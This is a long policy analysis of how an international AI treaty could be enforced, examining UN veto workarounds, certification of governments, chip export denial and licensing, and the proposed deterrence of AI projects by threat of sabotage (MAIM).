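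The same text appeared on the forum LessWrong as *Persuading Trump of a Proper US-China-Led AI Treaty*, where readers were sceptical. One argued that a government's record of rejecting treaties predicts more rejections. Another liked the idea but doubted that a small group of outsiders could win over such powerful people. Guerreschi replied that a tour of the United States in October 2025 had produced more than 85 meetings, 23 of them with policy officials at AI companies. That shows some access, but no government has yet offered to give up anything. In March 2026 the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI was planning a symposium in Rome. Its draft programme, *The ASI Race* (2026), lists as a central question whether anyone can design a process that leads to a treaty both the United States and China would sign.

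### Snapback as a model

The snapback procedure for Iran is one way governments have weakened the veto without abolishing it. Under it, a permanent member could use its veto to restore the old UN sanctions after 30 days, but not to prevent their return.

When Britain, France and Germany used the snapback mechanism against Iran in 2025, South Korea, as the Council's president, put forward the resolution that would have kept the sanctions lifted. Only Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan voted for it, as Mishra (2025) reports. Even with the nine votes it needed, the resolution would have failed, because Britain, France and the United States voted against it and each has a veto. A week later Russia and China tried to gain time with a draft that would have extended the nuclear deal and resolution 2231 until 18 April 2026, according to Security Council Report's *Vote on a Draft Resolution to Delay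 the “Snapback” of UN Sanctions* (2025). That draft also failed, and Russia and China still refuse to recognise the sanctions.

The Council had already imposed sanctions on Iran, and it lifted them under the deal. No such sanctions exist for AI, so in an AI version the Council would first have to adopt them, perhaps as a ban on supplying chips to a violator, and then suspend them for every country that joined the treaty. Any permanent member could veto the resolution adopting the sanctions.

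The treaty would also have to specify who could start the procedure. Any participant in the Iran deal could do so on its own judgement. If an AI treaty copied this, China or the United States could accuse the other without good evidence and then veto the resolution that would have spared the accused country. A safer rule would first require a finding of noncompliance from a board on which no member has a veto.

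Two other features of the Iranian procedure would suit AI badly. A prohibited training run might finish within the thirty days. The procedure was also due to expire in October 2025, ten years after the deal took effect. An AI treaty might have to last for decades, and if the Council had to renew the procedure, a permanent member could end it by vetoing the renewal.

None of the main AI proposals includes a snapback, whether Miotti's treaty, PauseAI's plans, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, MIRI's draft agreement or Guerreschi's essays. The closest idea is chips with renewable licences, which MIRI considered but left out of its draft.

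### Taking the case to the General Assembly

In 1950 Acheson, by then secretary of state, promoted another route around the veto, a General Assembly resolution known as Uniting for Peace. If a veto stops the Security Council from acting on a threat to the peace, the Assembly can recommend collective measures. Nine Council members or a majority of UN members can call an emergency session within 24 hours, and no permanent member can veto the request.

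The Assembly can only recommend measures. In 1951 it urged governments to stop sending arms, oil and other strategic goods to China, which was fighting UN forces in Korea. In March 2022, after Russia vetoed a Council resolution on its invasion of Ukraine, the Assembly voted 141 to 5 to demand that Russia withdraw, but Russia did not.

The embargo of 1951 is the more useful precedent for AI. The Assembly could recommend that governments stop supplying chips to a country that had broken the rules, which would make it somewhat easier politically for governments in the supply chain to do so. It could hardly recommend force, because the 1950 resolution allows that only for a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, and a secret training run would more likely count as a threat to the peace.

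The same AI proposals also leave out Uniting for Peace, although some refer to the General Assembly. MIRI's commentary mentions that the Chemical Weapons Convention sends grave cases to the Assembly as well as the Security Council. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes referring serious violations to a "multilateral enforcement body", on the model of the IAEA's reports to the Assembly and the Council. Participating countries might then restrict exports to the violator or cut off its access to shared computing power. Neither text explains what the Assembly should do after a veto. An agency could easily add the use of Uniting for Peace to its procedures, since the resolution already exists and needs no new consent from the permanent members. But the Assembly could only make a recommendation, which the United States or China could ignore.

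### What a government would get for its veto

Abolishing the veto, even for AI alone, would require amending the Charter. Under Article 108, all five permanent members have to ratify any amendment, so any one of them can block the change. They could instead promise in an AI treaty not to use the veto in certain cases, though a veto cast in breach of that promise would probably still block a resolution. France has long urged the five to make a similar promise about mass atrocities, but the United States, Russia and China have not accepted.

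A government would promise to give up its veto only if it expected to gain more from its rival losing the veto than it would lose by giving up its own. In 1946 the United States could expect this because it could count on most of the votes, but the Soviet Union could not. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) draws on work by Boudreaux and others to make a similar point about AI, that rivals are unlikely to see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's technological lead.

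AI is a more promising case in one respect. Zaidi and Dafoe think a rough balance of power might have made a symmetrical bargain easier in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb. Today both the United States and China have frontier developers, and neither could be sure of winning every vote in a new agency. But Zaidi and Dafoe also point out that AI's strategic value has no obvious limit, whereas more nuclear weapons add little once a country can reliably strike back after an attack. This makes a bargain harder, because a government that expects ever larger gains from its lead will want to keep the means to protect it.

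Some Americans in the 1940s suggested using threats to obtain Soviet consent. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed that the United States threaten to use atomic bombs against Soviet nuclear facilities unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan. Nobody could now make that threat to either of the two leading AI countries without risking a nuclear war.

A narrower bargain looks more realistic: the United States and China could each keep the veto for cases against themselves but promise not to shield anyone else. They would lose some influence over their partners, but each would face fewer new competitors and fewer dangerous projects abroad. Russia, Britain and France would have to make the same promise, or one of them could still protect a violator. The bargain would make Council action against other countries more dependable than it was for Iran in 2006, but it would leave the two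 leading developers as safe from punishment as they are now.

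## Certifying states and denying chips

Some proposals rely on trade for enforcement. Countries that follow the rules would stop buying AI from a violator, or stop selling it chips. Governments can restrict their own trade without the Security Council's permission, so no permanent member can veto these measures, though a powerful one can retaliate against the countries that adopt them.

### Certifying governments instead of companies

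Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, worked out the import side of this idea in most detail. They propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would audit governments, not companies. This is jurisdictional certification, and it would work as follows:

1. The IAIO and national regulators agree on minimum standards for AI companies and data centres.
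2. Each government writes the standards into its own law and supervises its own companies.
3. The IAIO checks that the laws exist and that the government can reliably enforce them. If so, it certifies the country.
4. Certified countries ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They may also withhold AI inputs, such as specialised chips.

As an example of a standard, Trager and colleagues suggest that governments license frontier models above a compute threshold such as 10^24 FLOP, companies that train with large amounts of computing power, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A licensed data centre could not rent computing power to an unlicensed developer. Miotti's draft treaty bans training above 10^24 FLOP, whereas this standard would allow it with a licence.

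The trade bans could be optional or compulsory. In the compulsory version, a country must adopt them to get its own certificate, so a government that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk losing its certificate too. Governments usually hope that others will take on the burden of punishing a violator, but under this version the punishment happens by default, and governments would have to organise to prevent it. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a shorter summary by Trager, Kreps and Harack, suggests that just a few major players could start the scheme and draw others in.

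Trager and colleagues rejected the IAEA's procedure, partly because they considered referral to the Security Council "highly politicized" and too slow for AI. They also worried that international inspectors in a leading laboratory would learn its secrets. Under their plan, a country's own regulator examines its companies, and the IAIO examines the regulator.

Powerful states could still have a veto through the IAIO's board, whose voting rule Trager and colleagues do not settle. They suggest that the countries with the most advanced AI might have reserved seats, as on the IAEA's Board, and they list consensus decisions as one general way to give powerful states more influence. If the board decided by consensus, the United States or China might be able to block the loss of its own certificate.

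The plan also excludes AI that a state builds under its direct authority for military or intelligence purposes. Trager and colleagues expect agreement on military AI to take longer and hope civilian rules will serve as a testing ground. In the meantime, a government could move a dangerous project into its defence ministry and keep its certificate.

### Planes, ships and banks

Trager and colleagues took the design from three organisations with no means of coercion of their own. ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, audits how well each government oversees aviation and publishes the results. It cannot ground a plane, but the US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines if that country's oversight falls short of ICAO standards. China and the European Union have related rules, so a country has to meet at least some of the standards if its airlines want to reach the largest markets.

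The International Maritime Organization audits governments in a similar way. Ports can turn away or detain ships from a country that does not meet the standards. Other countries' ships may also face costly inspections and delays if they have dealt with that country's ports.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering, evaluates a country's laws and how well they work. It publishes a "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring and a "black list" of more serious cases. In June 2026 it added Iraq and Bosnia and Herzegovina to the grey list and removed Namibia and Algeria, according to the US Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). Iran stayed on the black list, which exposes it to countermeasures by other countries.

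After an ICAO audit in 2016, Kyrgyzstan had to resolve a "significant safety concern", ICAO's term for a possible failure to oversee airlines, airports or air traffic properly. Experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States gave training on site, and France, Britain and Singapore hosted donated courses. ICAO later announced that the concern had been resolved. Trager and colleagues cite the case as an example of assistance, though it is hard to say how much the help contributed and how much the threat to Kyrgyz airlines did. The IAIO would offer similar help and could monitor companies for governments that lack the staff.

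The statistics they offer for these organisations are less persuasive. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 despite an enormous increase in passengers, but better aircraft must account for much of the fall. The share of countries complying with FATF's recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. Trager and colleagues concede that money laundering itself is hard to measure, so nobody can be sure how much the FATF has reduced it.

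AI is also harder to stop at a border than a plane or a ship, because a model can arrive as a file. A customs officer looking at a car cannot tell whether its designers used an uncertified model. Trager and colleagues admit that software is difficult to control and expect export rules to evolve. They mention techniques for marking digital files and the timber trade, where auditors trace certified wood from owner to owner. An import ban would probably work best against products with a visible seller, such as a paid chatbot or a cloud service.

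### Why chips give leverage

Supply denial avoids some of this difficulty because chips are physical goods that few companies can make. Nvidia, an American company, designs the vast majority of AI chips. Its main manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan, prints the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML in the Netherlands makes. ASML needs lenses from Zeiss in Germany. A country that loses access to any of these companies cannot easily find a replacement.

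Withholding chips affects a country sooner than withholding the machines that make them. AI chips are useful for only a few years, so a country that cannot buy new ones gradually falls behind. Chipmaking machines can supply a country for much longer, so Scher and colleagues would restrict them more tightly than chips.

Neither measure affects the chips a violator already owns. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes offline licensing, which would reach those too. Each chip would have a fixed budget of FLOP, after which it would shut down or slow severely until its operator obtained a new licence from an authority. The authority could refuse if the chip had moved to a prohibited country or its owner had broken the rules. The licence could arrive on physical media, so the system would work in a data centre with no internet connection.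 Intel already sells processors with features that customers can activate after purchase.

A simple version could be ready within a year as an update to firmware, the built-in software that runs a chip. But Al Ramiah and colleagues rate its resistance to tampering as low and warn that users might forge licences. Tamper-proof hardware would need several years of research. Limiting how many chips can work together looks less promising. They cite DeepMind work in which developers trained a model across separate groups of chips with about a hundredth of the usual data traffic between them.

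They would combine these controls with penalties for violations in the supply chain. A company that made undeclared transfers could lose access to essential components or face coordinated sanctions, and a chipmaker that exceeded its production quota could lose its licence. They are more cautious about action against governments. They accept that the body tracking the chips may have no formal authority over states, and expect governments to apply pressure by cutting off machines, design software and technical support.

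Al Ramiah and colleagues leave open whether a national regulator or a treaty body would issue the chip licences. If a leading AI country commits the violation, that choice matters more than the technology, because a government that issued licences for its own chips could renew them.

### A small country with an unlicensed developer

A developer in a small certified country could train a model with 10^24 FLOP on 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips without the licence that national law requires. The run would take about twelve days by MIRI's figures.

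The country does not automatically lose its certificate over the violation, because the IAIO judges governments rather than developers. If the regulator discovers the run, closes the project and fines the developer, the country keeps its certificate. The IAIO withdraws it only if the government cannot or will not act. Certified countries then stop buying the country's AI products, and chip exporters stop selling to it.

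A small country would probably give in, because it has no chip industry of its own and its AI companies need foreign customers. A permanent member could not veto the penalties to protect it, but could supply the chips itself. In the compulsory version, doing so would put that member's own certificate at risk. Existing export-control groups also have a "no undercut" policy to keep buyers from looking for a willing exporter.

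But the penalties would come too late to prevent the training run. Even if the government agreed to delete the model, nobody could be certain that no copy remained.

Offline licensing could stop the run before it finished. Each of the 1,000 chips has to perform about 10^21 FLOP. If a licence covered a tenth of that, every chip would need nine renewals, a little more than a day apart, and the authority could end the run soon after discovering it by refusing the next renewal. But the same limit would make every law-abiding data centre renew its licences almost daily. A higher limit would be more convenient, but it would let a violator compute for longer after the authority decided to refuse. Licensing would not affect chips without the mechanism.

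### The United States fails an audit

If Congress repealed the licensing law for frontier models, the IAIO could withdraw the American certificate but do nothing more. The penalty would have to come from other certified governments, such as Japan, South Korea, the members of the European Union and perhaps China.

These governments would have to ban goods that contain American AI, including software that their own companies use every day. China could bear this most easily, because its developers offer substitutes and would gain customers. The European Union could also hurt American companies, but its own users would suffer more than China's. Each government could also expect retaliation from Washington.

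In the compulsory version, a government that refused to join the ban would risk losing its own certificate. That threat would be credible if one or two small countries refused, but much less so if most members did. Trager and colleagues write that the departure of a key state could set off a cascade that reduced the scheme to its voluntary version, "if it survived at all".

In one real case, the FATF had rated the United States non-compliant on its rules for revealing who really owns a company. In 2021 Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act, which required millions of companies to report their owners. The FATF raised the rating to "largely compliant" in March 2024, according to its *United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering* (2024). The law addressed a criticism from the FATF, although the sequence alone doesn't prove that the FATF caused Congress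 to pass it.

The change lasted until March 2025, when a new administration exempted American companies from reporting, according to Mondaq's *US Corporate Transparency Act Beneficial Ownership Reporting Permanently Curtailed* (2026). The Treasury made the exemption permanent in August 2026 and said it would delete the information it held on Americans, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Final Rule Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for US Companies* (2026).

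The FATF published its next evaluation on 1 December 2026 and criticised the exemption. According to ABC Color's *El GAFI alerta de deficiencias contra el blanqueo en Estados Unidos* (2026), the United States has three years to correct its main deficiencies and goes into "enhanced follow-up", a closer form of monitoring. The report mentions no financial penalty.

This was milder than grey-listing, but it was not necessarily favouritism. The FATF was evidently willing to treat the United States more strictly than Canada. The United States received one of the top two ratings on nine of the FATF's eleven measures of effectiveness. Canada did so on only six but went into ordinary follow-up, according to Legal 500's *A Passing Grade With Homework* (2026).

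The case is encouraging for AI because the FATF publicly found fault with a permanent member of the Security Council. Under MIRI's draft agreement, an accused founder could prevent such a finding. The case is discouraging about penalties, however, because the prospect of a bad result did not stop the American government from abandoning the reform in March 2025 or making the exemption permanent less than four months before the FATF published its evaluation.

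### Whether chip-producing countries could punish the United States

In principle, the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan could constrain American AI developers even where the IAIO could not. American companies design the leading chips but depend on foreign factories and machines to make them. If Taiwan stopped shipping chips to the United States, American developers would soon have trouble expanding.

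Taiwan is very unlikely to do this, because it depends on the United States for weapons and support against China. The Netherlands has more freedom, but the United States also has leverage over ASML. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that American export controls extend to the company's lithography systems. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite Dutch and American restrictions on sales of these systems to China as a precedent for this kind of pressure. The Dutch were acting with Washington in that case, and acting against it would be much harder.

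The United States can also withhold finished AI models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a US government letter that required a licence to provide Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, anywhere. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. Governments planning sanctions against the United States would have to consider how much their own economies relied on American models.

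Even a complete embargo would leave the chips in American data centres running. Offline licensing could stop them if an international authority controlled the licences and the United States could not bypass them. Since Nvidia is an American company, the US government could order it to release firmware without the licence check. As with a snapback procedure, the United States would first have to accept a penalty that it could not later block, and then not interfere with the licensing.

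### What American chip controls have achieved

The United States has tried supply denial against China since 2022, which gives the best evidence of how it works. The policy has changed often:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Controls on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China |
| October 2023 | Further restrictions on AI chips |
| January 2025 | A worldwide framework that sorts countries into three tiers |
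| May 2025 | Withdrawal of the framework before its main obligations took effect |
| December 2025 | Permission to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to selected Chinese customers, with a 25% duty |
| November 2026 | Licences for chip exports to five more countries, and new checks on data centres that serve Chinese companies |

The controls have made AI development in China more difficult. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) finds that they raised its cost and uncertainty. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* reports that the president of the Chinese company Tencent said the November 2026 rule "sets everyone back in China".

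Chinese developers have nevertheless kept training strong models. DeepSeek used Nvidia's H800, which was designed to comply with American limits at the time, and made its models more efficient. Other companies seem to have obtained chips that the rules forbid. The Indian Express also describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models suggesting they were trained on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States has never allowed Nvidia to sell to China. If the study is right, the controls failed at the frontier, where a treaty would most need them to work. The study doesn't show whether the chips were smuggled or rented abroad.

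Chip smuggling is substantial. *5G CATS* (2026) cites an estimate that Nvidia chips worth $1 billion reached restricted destinations in the three months to July 2025. For comparison, Nvidia legally sold $2.4 billion of Hopper chips to China in the quarter that ended in October 2026. That month, American authorities arrested the owner of a Californian server business, whom they accuse of using false paperwork to send more than $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. A separate indictment alleges that smugglers used hairdryers to move serial-number labels onto dummy servers, according to dpa-AFX's *Neue US-Einschränkungen für Export von KI-Chips*.

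In the prosecutions that *5G CATS* describes, investigators worked out the chips' route from shipping and payment records months or years later. Export controls apply to the sale and don't reveal where a chip ends up. The Chip Security Act, a bill that passed a US House committee in March 2026, would require ways to check a chip's location. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) also cites a Reuters report that Nvidia has built its own location-checking technology.

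Chinese companies have also rented Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, for example in Malaysia. The November 2026 rule is meant to close this route as well as the smuggling routes. It requires licences for exports to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, and makes data centres examine their customers more closely. It is too early to tell whether the rule works.

The day after the rule came out, Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping even the Hopper chips it was licensed to sell to China. The company gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

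Denial also encourages the target to make its own chips, and a country already trying to replace foreign chips has less to fear from losing them. Huawei's Ascend 910C is weaker than Nvidia's best products but increasingly good enough for Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. American officials reportedly allowed the H200 sales partly to slow the shift to Chinese chips. The Chinese government considered letting companies import the H200 only if they also bought Chinese chips.

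China is the hardest country to deny chips to, because it has a large economy, a chip industry and many trading partners willing to resell. Most other countries would find it much harder to adapt to being cut off. If the treaty included China, they would also lose their most obvious alternative supplier.

The American controls also differ in purpose from a treaty sanction. They aim to slow a rival, and China cannot end them by passing an audit. They are fairly good evidence of how far chips leak and how a large country adapts, but very weak evidence of whether a government would change its policy to get its supply back. Their frequent changes also suggest that if one exporter controls the penalty, a violator may reasonably expect to bargain its way out.

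### Trade law and the charge of a cartel

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally forbid governments from discriminating between trading partners, and an import ban based on where a company trained its AI would do that. Trager and colleagues reply that exceptions in the rules let governments restrict trade to protect life and health, if they do not discriminate arbitrarily or use safety as a pretext for protecting their own industries. A separate agreement on technical barriers to trade favours rules that follow international standards, which the IAIO would provide.

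A ban might also have to pass a "necessity test". WTO judges would consider how important its aim is, how much it contributes to that aim, how severely it restricts trade, and whether a milder measure is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues think the bans would probably pass if they effectively reduced the risks. That seems plausible for a ban on a dangerous model, but it would be much harder to justify a ban on furniture because its designer had used an uncertified chatbot.

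They also rely on the exceptions for national security. One of these covers measures that governments take to meet their obligations under the UN Charter, so it would protect sanctions the Security Council ordered. A scheme meant to work without the Council would have to rely on the others, which cover a government's "essential security interests". A country that lost its certificate could dispute whether a missing licensing law threatened anyone's essential security.

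Trade law is probably a smaller obstacle than retaliation. The WTO's appeals body stopped hearing new cases in 2019, so a government that loses a dispute can leave it unresolved by appealing. The United States would be more likely to answer a ban with tariffs or export controls than to wait for a ruling.

The political objection is that a few rich countries would decide who may have computing power. China's foreign ministry called the November 2026 rule "economic coercion" and accused the United States of interfering in China's trade with other countries. Al Ramiah and colleagues name OPEC, the cartel through which oil exporters coordinate production, as one model for limiting how many chips the world makes. Such quotas would probably raise chip prices even for countries that had broken no rule.

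Trager and colleagues would give countries without frontier AI seats on the IAIO's board, and the IAIO or another body would help them get access to safe AI. The standards would be the same for every country, and a country that lost its certificate could recover it by meeting them.

But Trager and colleagues expect a certificate to be necessary, not sufficient, for buying chips, because current export restrictions also depend on other considerations. China could therefore be certified and still be refused. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues offers buyers more, because it presumes that chip sales between members will go ahead. Without a promise like this, the threat of losing American chips would give China little reason to pass an audit, because it is already barred from buying the best ones.

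## Deterrence by threat of sabotage in place of an institution

Trade penalties cannot take away the chips that a violator already owns, but sabotage can disable them. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argued that states will hold back from seeking AI dominance because rivals can threaten to sabotage their projects. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). In its simplest form, MAIM requires no agency, finding of noncompliance or Security Council vote.

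David Abecassis, a co-author of MIRI's draft agreement, recalls in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) that others had already suggested using force against AI projects. In 2023 MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. He wanted force to back an agreement, whereas Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought the threat of force could restrain governments without one.

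### Why rivals would interfere

According to this argument, a government that alone had superintelligence might develop new weapons much faster than anyone else and perhaps disable its rivals' nuclear forces. Promises to use the system peacefully would not reassure those rivals, who would also be in danger if the government lost control of it. They would therefore rather disrupt the project than wait for it to succeed.

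Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, argue that rivals could sabotage a frontier AI project because it needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that developers cannot easily put them underground. They add that security at most AI companies is lax, that powerful states could block the chip supply chain for months or years, and that protecting a project against all this would take time and money its developers would rather spend on competing.

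The responses form an escalation ladder. A government would start with espionage and covert interference, move on to open cyberattacks and then to physical attacks on AI facilities, and in the worst case threaten targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest responses gives the other side a chance to back down.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang believed that states were already approaching this situation, much as the nuclear powers had come to deter each other through mutual assured destruction (MAD), and they wanted governments to make it more stable. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, separates the prediction that sabotage will restrain AI development from the recommendation that governments should help it do so.

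There is little sign so far that MAIM's prediction has come true. Abecassis asked in April 2025 why nobody could yet see threats or sabotage against AI projects, apart from export controls. Michael Mazarr works at RAND, an American research organisation that often advises the US government. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he writes that American officials assume they can stay ahead and that Chinese experts see a gradual competition with no approaching moment of defeat.

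The recommendation involves considerable cooperation. Governments would discuss which projects they could not tolerate, explain how they might respond, and build data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. They would also avoid protecting AI projects so heavily that rivals could not disrupt them. Hendrycks and Khoja say that the minimal version needs no new treaty, but more stable versions include verification and enforcement. They describe MAIM as a way to get through "some years" until governments can move to something easier to verify. They do not say whether an international agency should do the verifying.

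### The rival as inspector and judge

Compared with the IAEA's procedure, MAIM gives every step to the rival state:

| Step | Agency modelled on the IAEA | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering evidence | International inspectors | The rival's intelligence services |
| Deciding whether a state has gone too far | A vote of the agency's board | The rival's leaders |
| Choosing a penalty | The Security Council, where a permanent member can use its veto | The rival's leaders |
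| Carrying it out | All UN members | The rival's cyber or military forces |

An accused government cannot use a Security Council veto to stop a rival from starting a sabotage operation. If the rival is a permanent member, it can also use its own veto afterwards to block Council action against the operation.

The accused government loses the chance to answer the evidence before the penalty. The government judging it is also its main competitor and gains from slowing the project whether or not the project is dangerous. A government might hesitate to abuse this power if its rival could retaliate in kind, but a country without that ability lacks this protection. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, where the threat was mostly one-sided.

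Most countries would have no say, because they cannot disrupt an American or Chinese project, yet they would have to live with the consequences if the two countries misjudged each other. Some of them would at least have a vote on an agency's board.

### Red lines

Abecassis tests MAIM against a checklist drawn from general work on deterrence. A state has to know which actions are forbidden, and its rival has to be able to detect them. The threatened response must be believable, and the harm it would do to the state must outweigh what the state expects to gain from a forbidden action.

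Hendrycks's clearest red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without human help and design their own successors. He and Khoja think this is the most likely route to a sudden, decisive lead, and also a likely way to lose control of AI.

Abecassis thinks this line comes much too late. Once a company's systems can do the research by themselves, the company may need very little time to turn them into a military advantage. It could also approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack, a tactic known as salami slicing. AI already speeds up researchers' work to some degree, and each new model may speed it up a little more. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think the early stages of self-improvement have arguably begun, given how much AI engineering now relies on coding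 agents. If so, a rival would have to decide how much automation is too much while the amount keeps rising.

An earlier line based on what a model can do would not help much either. Companies train models to be better at programming in general, which also makes the models better at AI research. The companies cannot predict precisely how good a new model will be, and they may discover more of its abilities months after training, when somebody connects it to better tools.

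Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not need an exact threshold. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without specifying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival seems willing to test this. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO territory. NATO countries have not announced exactly what would lead them to shoot one down, but the possibility probably still restrains Russia.

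In these examples, a pilot knows when he is near a border and a government knows when it is attacking a power grid. A government that allows one more improvement in automated research, however, may not realise that its rival considers it decisive. Hendrycks and Khoja would deal with this through constant discussion and, if that failed, through early, mild sabotage as a warning. They also say MAIM works even if nobody can tell who carried out the sabotage. But anonymous sabotage makes a poor warning, because the target may blame a technical fault or the wrong country, and it cannot negotiate with a government it has not identified.

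Abecassis would move the line back to the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, which outsiders can see much more easily than they can judge a model's abilities. But such a line would also stop a lot of harmless AI development. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that better verification could support such earlier lines, so the disagreement is partly about how much AI progress to give up for a wider safety margin.

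### Seeing a rival's progress

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Delaney and his IAPS colleague Peter Wildeford argue that a rival might miss the danger altogether. They contrast AI with nuclear missiles, which a country under attack can usually see coming. A government could hide a data centre underground or spread training over many sites. Even if it hid nothing, other countries might struggle to judge how dangerous its systems were.

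Jason Ross Arnold develops the problem further in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Hendrycks edits AI Frontiers, which published both this criticism and his reply. Arnold thinks chips, computing power and data centres are unreliable signs of progress, because new algorithms can matter just as much. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, partly because it needed less computing power than they expected.

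A government can therefore make two kinds of mistake. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and take it for a race to superintelligence, and the United States would sabotage a harmless project. Or they might overlook a new kind of model and do nothing until it was too late. Fear of the second mistake makes the first more likely. If each side also expects the other to strike on weak evidence, each has a reason to strike first.

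More spying is a risky remedy because an agent who can report on a rival's progress can usually steal its methods too, so the rival may see monitoring as part of the race. The rival will also have good reason to hide its work and spread false information about it.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility raises the chance of war, but they think it would do so in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They expect most recursions to take months or years, which would leave time to respond. Their first point fairly answers the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it doesn't show that announcing a policy of sabotage reduces it, since a frightened government may read preparations for sabotage as preparations for war.

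### Whether sabotage would stop a project

Abecassis distinguishes "deterrence by denial", in which a state gives up because it expects to fail, from "deterrence by punishment", in which it gives up because the harm it would suffer elsewhere would outweigh the benefit of success. MAIM relies mainly on denial, which tends to be less dangerous but works only if the attack is very likely to succeed.

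Abecassis doubts that sabotage would be effective. A developer whose training run goes wrong can return to an earlier saved version. The Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran, often cited as a great success, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Abecassis also took part in war games in which the United States and China sabotaged each other's AI projects, and the attacks slowed development on both sides but never halted it. He admits that this is a small sample, and the results of a war game can only reflect its designers' assumptions.

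If sabotage merely delays a project, a government that expects to dominate the world may accept the delay. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, argue in the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a government that halts its own programme loses roughly what it would lose in an attack, so it may as well carry on and hope that no attack comes. To deter it, a rival would have to threaten more than the AI project, and such punishment would carry a much greater risk of war.

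Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined government. The threat of sabotage might steer that government away from the riskiest methods, such as a recursion, and would force it to spend money on protection instead of research. If it went ahead anyway and refused all talks, its rivals would at least know what it intended. This is a much weaker claim than the name "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" suggests, because the malfunction would not be assured.

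The claim also depends on AI projects staying vulnerable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, warns that if developers learned to resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, only missile strikes would remain as a threat, which would be dangerously unstable. Delaney therefore suggests that governments that favour MAIM should not aim for the highest level of cybersecurity. But weaker security would also make it easier for criminals and other governments to steal the model.

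### Keeping retaliation contained

MAD works because neither side can destroy the other's ability to retaliate. Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses this logic because it calls for striking first. He thinks neither the United States nor China could strike the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Each would grow more suspicious of the other, and he and his RAND colleagues feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

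The target can also deter the sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 American nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might decide that possible domination by an American superintelligence is a smaller risk than nuclear war. The United States could encourage that view by promising massive retaliation and protecting its data centres.

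Hendrycks and Khoja consider the comparison with MAD unhelpful because MAIM is about prevention and doesn't depend on retaliation. The saboteur does act before it suffers any attack, but it still has to consider whether the target will retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja have a better answer in the escalation ladder, since a government is unlikely to start a nuclear war over a corrupted training run. But the steps a determined developer would take seriously are the higher ones, which are also the most likely to start a war.

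Delaney has put rough numbers on the whole argument, taking the United States as the leader:

- a 70% chance that China expects an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless
- a 60% chance that China, if it expects this, carries out sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months
- a 60% chance that the United States then backs down

Multiplied together, these give about 25%. The figures are one researcher's judgement, and he notes that a war over Taiwan would make attacks on data centres easier to contemplate. They still show how a chain of fairly plausible steps can produce an unlikely result. A one-in-four chance would be a weak basis for global safety, though it could be better than the chance that the Security Council would act against one of its permanent members.

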